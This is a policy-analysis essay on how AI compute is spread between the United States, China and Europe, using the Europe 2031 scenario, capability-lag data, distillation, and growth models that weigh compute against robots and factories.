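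In the epilogue of Europe 2031, set in 2034, Caroline argues that Europe could have reached 15% or even 20% of world compute within five years. She wanted to cut permit times from two years to three months and build datacentres at closed power plants that still had grid connections. In her view, American companies would have paid for much of the construction because opening a site a month earlier was worth billions to them. Europe could then have served most of its own customers, and Washington would have been reluctant to cut Europe off because it risked losing so much capacity.

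A 15% share in 2031 would be about 55 gigawatts, 34 more than in the main forecast. At Epoch AI's $38 billion per gigawatt, the extra capacity would cost about $1.3 trillion. The Commission's plan to triple European datacentre capacity requires €200 billion by 2036, mostly from private investors, according to Science|Business' *Europe 2031 scenario offers stark message about consequences of European inaction* (2026). In Europe 2031, most of the extra capacity opens in 2030 and 2031. If all of it did, it would make up about a quarter of the capacity added worldwide in those two years.

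Chipmakers are already producing at close to their limit, so Europe 2031 assumes that more compute in Europe means less elsewhere. The American share would fall by about 9 percentage points and China's by about 1.5, with a slight loss for other countries. These figures don't quite add up, because Europe gains 9.4 points while the United States and China together lose 10.5, so other countries would have to gain about a point. The American and Chinese losses are probably left over from the May draft, which gave the same figures but a lower starting share for Europe.

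### Criticism of the scenario

Frederike makes the most detailed criticism in her July 2026 essay, *Europe 2031 is a bet, not a forecast*. She calculates that 55 gigawatts running continuously would use about 480 terawatt-hours a year, more than Germany used in 2024. Real datacentres would probably draw 60% to 80% of that, about 290 to 385 terawatt-hours. Even the lower figure is nearly five times what all European datacentres used in 2024, and Frederike doubts Europe could supply it without harming its climate goals.

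She also questions what Europe would get in return. The plan depends on American cloud companies, which would build there only if Europe offered them good terms, such as tax breaks and guaranteed electricity. They would mainly use the sites to run American models. Europe would host more datacentres but would depend even more on the companies that control the models and set the prices.

Juijn accepts part of this. He told Science|Business that European ownership of all these datacentres would be ideal but was no longer realistic, and that American companies could fill the gap while Europe built its own cloud industry. He expects compute to become so scarce that American developers will have little commercial reason to serve Europe. If he is right, waiting for European suppliers would leave Europe short of compute. If compute becomes plentiful, Europe could buy access without making large concessions.

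Frederike argues that the story in Europe 2031 undermines its own proposal. The proposal is for Washington to guarantee European access to AI in exchange for a partnership, but in the story Washington cuts that access as soon as compute is scarce. This is a good argument against relying on a written guarantee, but a weaker one against the idea of deterrence, because Europe has about 5% of world compute in the story and would have 15% under the proposal. Still, the June order also cut off Anthropic's paying customers in the US, which suggests that commercial losses may not deter Washington.

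Her broader objection is that the proposal works only if several uncertain claims are all true. AI has to spread through the economy within years, and the best models have to keep a lasting lead. That lead also has to be valuable to their owners and to the countries that use them. Finally, Europe has to be able to compete in robotics. If each of these five claims had an 80% chance of being true and they were independent, the chance that all five were true would be:

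0.8⁵ = about 33%

The real probability could be higher, because the claims probably aren't independent and fast progress in AI would make several of them more likely. Europe might also benefit from more compute even if one of the claims were false. But the calculation shows that a scenario can be unlikely even when each step in it is plausible.

*Europe 2031: A Response, and Call for Open-Ended Inquiry* similarly objects that the scenario's case for building datacentres rests on unstated assumptions. Frederike adds that the scenario details the consequences of doing too little, but not those of spending heavily on a mistaken view of AI. She suggests that cheap open-weight models may be good enough for most uses, or that a financial crash could leave investors with unprofitable datacentres.

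A set of scenarios can show this uncertainty better than a single story. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* describes five futures, grouped by whether AI progress slows, continues or accelerates sharply. The think tank CFG points to the scenarios used in climate research, which pair several storylines with modelled economic data. Readers can then see which policies work in most of the scenarios. A single story is better at showing how one event leads to another, which is partly why *Europe 2031* has been influential. Neither approach gives the probability of any outcome.

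### What 2026 data can already test

Europe 2031's forecast of world growth has held up so far. Epoch AI found that world compute, measured in 8-bit operations, grew by a factor of 2.6 in the year to November 2026. Newer chips do more work per watt, so capacity in gigawatts should have grown more slowly, which is compatible with the forecast factor of 2.2.

Europe 2031 forecasts that the American share of compute will fall from 80% to a little under 70% by 2031, but customs data for six months of imports show the United States taking a growing share of new compute. That period is too short to settle a five-year forecast, and large sites in the Gulf and India may open later. However, the November export rule could slow the growth that Europe 2031 forecasts in other countries. For instance, it requires licences for advanced chips going to Brazil, where the forecast includes 2.5 gigawatts of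 announced projects.

It will be clearer in early 2027 whether Europe has reached 2 gigawatts. If the Narvik site opens on time, it would add 92 megawatts, less than 5% of that total.

The June suspension came much sooner than the story's restrictions on access to AI, which begin in 2029. AI World treated it as evidence that the story was already coming true. The resemblance is only partial, because Washington acted on security grounds, while in the story it rations scarce compute and favours American users. The suspension shows that the United States can cut Europe off at short notice, but it is little evidence of whether compute will become scarce enough to ration.

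### Whether China could overtake the United States after 2030

Some forecasters who expect the United States to stay well ahead until 2030 think China has a serious chance of overtaking it afterwards. By then China might have its own EUV machines to make advanced chips, and it would have enough electricity for datacentres, while American companies might be short of it.

China would catch up with the United States in computing power only if the United States ran short of electricity and China had EUV machines. An electricity shortage alone would slow the United States and send Nvidia's chips to other countries, but export controls would still keep most of them out of China. If China had EUV machines but the United States had enough electricity, China would still be trying to catch a country whose computing power kept growing.

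The time needed depends on how much faster China grows:

Years to catch up = ln(American lead) ÷ ln(Chinese growth ÷ American growth)

Europe 2031 forecasts that the United States will have about 4.6 times China's capacity in 2031. If a Chinese gigawatt provided half as much compute as an American one, which is within the range estimated earlier, the United States would have about 9 times China's computing power.

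| Chinese growth per year from 2031 | China matches the US in gigawatts | China matches the US in computing power |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 2040 | 2044 |
| 2 times | 2035 | 2036 |

Better Chinese chips would bring the second date closer to the first, and a halt in American growth would bring both forward. But China would have to keep doubling its capacity for several years, while Europe 2031 expects world capacity to grow by only a quarter a year. China would need many EUV machines to do this, and Epoch AI doesn't expect it to have any before the 2030s. On these assumptions, China could overtake the United States in the mid-2030s, but it could do so in 2031 or 2032 only if the American build-out failed.

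China might challenge the leading American developer sooner by concentrating its compute. AI Futures Project's *Why America wins* describes a scenario in which China has 15% of the world's compute and puts two thirds of it into one national project. That project would have 10% of the world's compute, and the leading American developer would have 15% to 20%, at most twice as much.

China's current share makes this harder. If China has 5% to 10% of world compute, two thirds of that is about 3% to 7%, and the American project would have two to six times as much. In the scenario, China also starts to pool its compute in 2026, but late that year ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent were still buying chips and building datacentres separately.

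Europe would find it even harder to compete for the largest training runs. Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training* projects that the largest runs will each draw 4 to 16 gigawatts in 2030. Europe's total projected capacity for 2031 is 21 gigawatts, divided among about a hundred sites with different owners.

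## How computing and automation capacity could turn into power

Governments care about compute and robots largely because either might bring economic or military power. Some writers expect the country with the most compute to build the best AI models, and then to widen its lead once AI does AI research. Others stress how many AI systems a country can run at once, how widely its businesses use them, or how much its factories can make. The United States has the advantage if compute matters most, and China does if factories matter most. All these arguments mix present measurements with conjecture about AI systems that don't exist yet.

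### Whether more compute means better models

American companies have the most compute and have also built the best models. Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and American models have led it since 2023. But Chinese models have trailed by only seven months on average, and Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, trail by even less.

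Two government bodies have made similar comparisons. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on hacking and related skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro in five domains. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* adds a test of reasoning about photos of furniture assembly.

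| Source and test | Models compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, capabilities index, since 2023 | Chinese and American | 7 months on average (4 to 14) |
| Epoch AI, capabilities index, January to May 2026 | Open-weight and closed | 4 months on average |
| AISI, cyber tasks, most of 2025 | Open-weight and closed | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, cyber tasks, 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, against closed models | 4 to 7 months |
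| CAISI, five domains, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, against the best models | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, furniture assembly, 2026 | Open-weight and closed | About 7 months |

The four-month figure is probably too low. The same Epoch AI data show an average gap of 8 points, and OpenAI took more than eight months to improve by that much, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. Developers can also tune their models to well-known tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compares public benchmarks with private ones and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. (Private testers sometimes run open models through outside providers whose versions perform worse, which would exaggerate it.)

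These comparisons also leave out unreleased models. CAISI, for example, tracks each country's best publicly released models. A laboratory that uses a stronger model internally would be further ahead than it appears from its products.

### How a tenfold compute gap can leave a small lag

In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Epoch AI's training estimates show how a Chinese company could still stay close.

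| Model | Released | Index score | Operations used in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 126 | 21 × 10²⁴ |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 147 | 500 × 10²⁴ |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 150 | 66 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 146 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | January 2026 | 148 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ |

Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 less than six months later, with about a eleventh of the training compute. It used little more than a quarter of GPT-4's compute and scored 22 points higher. The compute needed for a given level of performance falls quickly, so a follower that waits a few months can reach the level much more cheaply. (Epoch AI calls its estimates for GPT-5 and Grok 4 speculative.)

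A follower can gain this efficiency by inventing better methods, copying the leader's, or learning from the leader's models. Epoch AI doubts that invention favours the follower. Testing new ideas takes a lot of compute, and the richest laboratories produced many of the most important ones, including the first reasoning models.

Copying works better. Several competitors had their own reasoning models within months of OpenAI releasing its first, o1. But large developers also copy small ones, particularly when the small ones publish their models. Even a company that understood a new method immediately might need three months for a training run, and the leader would keep improving its models in the meantime.

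Distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers, helps the follower most. Training on about 4 billion tokens, or pieces of text, from DeepSeek's R1 can give another model much of R1's ability, and MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Anthropic's Claude. But small models lose much of the original's ability. R1 scored 71.5% on a test of graduate-level science, a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%.

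Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation makes a tenfold compute gap several times smaller in effect but doesn't close it. The small lag is therefore weak evidence that compute doesn't matter, because it is small partly as a result of someone else using the compute first. The leader could also make distillation harder by keeping its best models for selected customers.

Evidence on whether the gap is widening or narrowing is mixed. In April 2026 Epoch AI thought it was unlikely to narrow much over the next two or three years and could widen as American companies built more datacentres. It quoted Zhipu's chief executive, Tang Jie, as saying the gap may already be widening. But AISI has since found that the gap on cyber tasks is smaller than it was in 2025.

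Europe has one of the 64 leading models on Keynes's count, fewer than its compute alone would predict. The Sines campus in Portugal, running at 20% of its rated speed, could do all the arithmetic for Kimi K2.5's training run in about five days. European developers therefore have enough chips nearby for one such run, but they probably lack the compute for the many experiments before it, as well as money and researchers.

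### What automated AI research could change

A lead of a few months might become decisive if AI systems took over AI research. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* explains that research could keep doubling if each doubling of effort on algorithms at least doubled their quality, with the number of chips unchanged. The same chips could then do twice as much research, which would lead to another doubling, until some other limit intervened.

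If each doubling of effort brought only 0.7 of a doubling in quality, the process would fade:

1 + 0.7 + 0.7² + 0.7³ + … = 3.3 doublings, or about a tenfold gain

If the value is 1 or more, the sum has no limit. Studies of past research are consistent with values above or below 1, though 80,000 Hours thinks there is a good chance the true value is above 1.

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill describe two other feedback loops in *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?*, which they call a rough research note. In one, AI designs better chips, and in the other, it helps to produce more of them. Producing more chips requires factories and machines as well as algorithms, so a country couldn't rely on its software lead alone.

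Compute would determine how many automated AI researchers a country could run and how many experiments they could carry out. If AI progressed four times as fast, a four-month lag would equal 16 months of progress at the present rate, so followers could fall much further behind in capability while staying four months behind in time.

It is uncertain whether they could keep copying. A commenter on a forum version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* argues that leaks would become rare once AI systems had replaced the human researchers who know the secrets. But developers need revenue, and selling access to a model gives competitors a chance to learn from it. In April 2026 Epoch AI thought AI was giving research at most a noticeable speed-up, so the possibility of a runaway leader is still conjecture.

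### How many AI systems a country can run

Even if two countries had equally good models, the one with more compute could run more copies. By the customs figures, the United States has about seven times China's compute, and about 14 times the EU's if the EU's share is 5%. For work that divides into many separate tasks, such as checking software for flaws, the United States could therefore get several times as much done. The ratio is rough, because running models also depends on memory, and many of the chips are now used to select advertisements or videos for users.

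Cheaper models could offset part of the difference. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) quotes Mozilla's technology chief, Raffi Krikorian, as saying that they can cost up to 50 times less for routine tasks. Prices include profit margins, so they are a poor guide to compute. But if, for example, a Chinese model needed a fifth of the compute of an American one for the same task, China's 10% of world compute would do as much as 50% would with the American model.

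That advantage would disappear if Americans switched to the Chinese model, which they can do when its weights are open. They would gain the same efficiency and again have seven times as many copies.

Revenue gives some idea of how much AI is used today. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Lower Chinese prices explain some of this gap, so the Chinese companies' systems may do more than a tenth as much work as those of the two American companies.

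The United States also has a reserve of compute, since the five best-resourced laboratories probably used less than half of the world's compute at the end of 2025. A government could redirect some of the rest in an emergency, but the reserve may shrink. In an example from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of world compute, and their compute grows a third faster than the industry's, reaching about 80% of the total within five years.

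### Whether spreading a technology matters more than inventing it

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that countries gain most from a general-purpose technology, such as electricity, by spreading it throughout the economy. Before the First World War, Germany led in new industries such as chemicals, but in Ding's account the United States gained more because it used new machine tools across many industries and trained large numbers of ordinary engineers to work with them. Ding has also argued that China is better at producing new technology than at spreading it.

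Economic data partly support his argument. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) estimate that productivity growth from 1950 to 2023 would have been 87% lower if American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950 but had kept improving the machines they already used. Most of the growth came from using machines for more kinds of work. The estimate is preliminary, and the economists relied on ChatGPT to identify which tasks businesses had automated in each period.

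If Ding is right, Europe's position is better than its compute suggests, because its firms appear to use AI almost as widely as American ones. But the surveys don't show how much those firms have changed their work.

Open-weight models could speed up this spread. According to *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and other multi-step tasks behind Anthropic's revenue growth. A European manufacturer could run such a model without a large budget or an American supplier. But its competitors everywhere could do the same, so the country with the most trained workers and adaptable firms would benefit most.

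The main objection to Ding's argument is that AI may spread much faster than electricity did. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) expects adopting AI workers to be more like hiring skilled recruits than installing a new kind of machine. He considers a few years of delay negligible compared with the uncertainty over when such AI will exist. Yet he also calculates that if economies doubled every year, a two-year head start would give a country four times its competitor's output. At that rate, a country that adopted AI three years late would have an eighth of its competitor's output, so the speed of adoption would greatly affect relative power.

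### Whether factories decide

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought use the term "industrial explosion" for rapid growth in which machines build more machines. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a podcast with Davidson and Will MacAskill, describes three phases, in which AI first directs human workers, then robots build more robots without human labour, and finally machines build products atom by atom.

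Binder, who works for the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, has tried to calculate the speed of the second phase. He used American input-output tables from 2017, which cover 402 industries, and records of the equipment each industry owns. If robots supplied all the labour and the economy reinvested everything it could, physical output would double about once a year, or every 20 months if half went to consumers. Construction delays would slow this, but output would still double in well under two years.

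Robots would be a small part of the cost. A $30,000 robot that worked around the clock in place of a worker paid $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks. Growth would be slower at first because there are few suitable robots and factories. Binder estimates that electricity generation would take about four years to double, then another two to double again.

China would have the best starting position. It has about nine times as many manufacturing workers as the United States for AI to direct, and it installs 9.2 times as many robots. At one doubling a year, America would need a head start of just over three years to make up the difference in robots:

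log₂(9.2) = 3.2 doublings

In a comparison that counts only robots, a seven-month lead in AI would be worth only a factor of 1.5. This is the strongest reason to think that China could fall behind in AI models and still win in industry, a possibility that Davidson and MacAskill discuss. But an automated Chinese economy would also need huge numbers of AI chips. Binder's tables give a price for those chips but don't show how Huawei could make them without better chipmaking machines.

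Jones and Tonetti give the main argument for slower growth. In their model, every product depends on many tasks, and the tasks that improve slowly are "weak links". Suppose a product requires two tasks that can only partly make up for each other:

Output = 1 ÷ (1/A + 1/B)

If A and B are both 10, output is 5. If AI increases A to 1,000, output rises only to 9.9, and even an infinite A would not take it above 10. In the economists' simulation, growth reaches just 2.5% a year by 2075 if AI continues past patterns of automation. If the whole economy automates as quickly as the computer industry has, growth explodes, but not until around 2060.

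Binder replies that workers would move to the tasks that machines couldn't do. If people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers. This is reasonable for simple factory work but less so for tasks that require years of training. The disagreement is mostly about timing, since Binder asks what happens after AI can do all human mental work, while Jones and Tonetti estimate how long the last tasks will take to automate.

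Another economic study, by Trammell and Korinek, supports Binder on one important point. They find that fully automating production would greatly raise growth by itself, while automating research alone might not. A country could therefore lead in AI research without getting an industrial explosion.

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) examines whether the winner could leave everyone else behind. Normally, two economies that grow at the same percentage rate keep the same relative size. If growth speeds up as an economy gets larger, an early lead widens:

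Y(t) = Y₀ ÷ (1 − kY₀t)

Here Y₀ is starting output and k sets how quickly growth accelerates. Suppose one economy starts at 2, the other at 1, and k is 0.05 a year. After nine years, the first reaches 20 and the second 1.8, so the first economy's lead has grown from twofold to elevenfold.

Trade and copying make it harder for one country to outgrow the rest. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so other countries could trade among themselves and grow faster. American AI companies would also earn most by selling their services to places with workers and factories. For example, an American system might direct staff at a German plant to build better robots, which would then be in Germany. Forethought tentatively concludes that a leader could outgrow everyone else only with a large, coordinated effort to keep its technology from spreading.

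### Cyber operations, drones and command systems

Among military uses of AI, capabilities are easiest to measure in cyber operations. The lag of a few months that AISI found gives the United States little time to fix weaknesses before a similar hacking tool is freely available. Anyone can modify an open-weight model and remove its safeguards. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that leaders of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned in June that AI was months away from dramatically speeding up cyber threats.

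In May 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later, the Chinese company Moonshot released a model that rivalled the best American ones on important benchmarks, according to Axios. The release shows that such estimates can quickly go out of date, though it doesn't refute Amodei's, because a model can rival others on those benchmarks without matching them at difficult cyberattacks.

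Weak links slow economic growth and also make attacks more dangerous, because an attacker needs only one way in. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that damage to a single link can be very costly, for example if someone uses AI to hack the financial system. Extra compute would let attackers search more systems and defenders check their own, but test results can't show which side would gain more in a real conflict.

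Drone production depends much more on factories. Russia and Ukraine make small drones by the million, and both have relied heavily on Chinese motors, batteries and electronics. China's advantage is its supply of cheap parts, which robot statistics measure only indirectly. Binder expects a fully automated economy to outproduce its rivals in every kind of weapon, but drone makers still depend on human labour.

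Command systems use AI to combine reports from satellites, drones and other sensors and to suggest targets. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology studied an American army corps that used one such system, Maven, in exercises. In 2024 she reported the corps' estimate that about 20 people could do targeting work that had taken some 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The estimate came from the system's users, and faster targeting doesn't guarantee better decisions. Still, the estimate suggests that software and training can matter as much as the number of chips.

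Davidson and MacAskill also discuss whether having twice a rival's economic output could amount to a 30-year technological lead, enough for military dominance. That seems doubtful as a general rule. The Dutch economy is a small fraction of China's, yet the Dutch company ASML makes chipmaking machines that China can't.

### An illustration with compute and robots

The importance of compute relative to factories largely determines which country looks strongest. The following calculation is an illustration, not a measure of power. It combines each region's share of compute with its share of new industrial robots in a weighted geometric mean:

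Score = (share of compute)^w × (share of new robots)^(1 − w)

The weight w is 1 if only compute matters and 0 if only robots do.

| | Compute | New robots | Score, w = 0.1 | Score, w = 0.5 | Score, w = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 72% | 6.4% | 8 | 21 | 39 |
| China | 10% | 59% | 49 | 24 | 16 |
| EU | 5% | 10% | 9 | 7 | 6 |

The United States leads China only if the weight on compute is above about 0.53:

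ln(59 ÷ 6.4) ÷ [ln(59 ÷ 6.4) + ln(72 ÷ 10)] = 2.22 ÷ 4.20 = 0.53

The EU leads the United States only if the weight is below about 0.14. It never leads China, which has more of both.

Small changes in the inputs can reverse the result. With shares of all working robots instead of new ones (8% for the United States and 45% for China), the threshold falls to 0.47, and the United States leads at equal weights. The EU's compute figure of 5% comes from a different source than the American and Chinese figures, and all three leave out compute that a country rents abroad. Robots are also only a small part of what factories need.

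The result depends on the choice of formula, which lets a large amount of compute make up for a shortage of robots. If the two couldn't replace each other at all, each region would be limited by the smaller of its two shares, and China would lead with 10%, ahead of the United States with 6.4% and the EU with 5%.

No one knows how much weight to give compute relative to factories, because there is no historical record of AI compute turning into national power. The right weighting probably also depends on the purpose. Compute would matter more in a cyber conflict, and factories in a long war fought with drones and shells.

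### Options for middle powers

Countries other than the United States and China could pool their compute. They have received about 18% of the world's AI compute since 2022, more than China has, so a joint project could in principle support many experiments and large training runs. But American companies own or rent much of that capacity, and governments compete for sites and jobs. The EU alone has taken almost two years to go from announcing its gigafactories to collecting bids, and a group that included Japan, India and Canada would have even more interests to reconcile.

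They could also build their own models without trying to lead. Kimi K2.5 shows that a developer can come close to the frontier with relatively little training compute, so Keynes's figure of roughly €800 billion for a European frontier model is less relevant here. A model a few months behind would be good enough for many government and business uses. But followers learn partly from the leaders' models. If those became unavailable, the lag could grow, perhaps most in areas such as cyber defence where a few months matter.

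Aligning with a superpower offers better technology sooner. In *Response to the EU Cloud and AI Development Act Call for Evidence*, Shamir and Negele (2025) of RAND Europe recommend a version of this for Europe that they call "strategic indispensability". They want the EU to aim for a share of world compute, such as 15% by 2030, to give it bargaining power when it seeks access to chips and frontier models. They also propose approving large sites within a fixed period, such as 120 days, and protecting strategic datacentres well enough to reassure American chip suppliers.

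Their target is close to the one in *Europe 2031*, but this isn't independent support, since Daan Juijn contributed to that scenario and gave them feedback. The target is also almost three times Europe's 2031 share in the scenario's main forecast.

US allies have bargaining power now because Washington would need them in any attempt to outgrow China. By Forethought's figures, the United States alone produces about a quarter of the world's output, but together with its allies it produces more than half. Forethought also warns that once a bloc has outgrown the rest of the world, its strongest members could outgrow the other members. The June suspension showed that Washington can already cut off allies when it sees a security risk. Aligning with China carries a similar risk, and China has few advanced chips to share.
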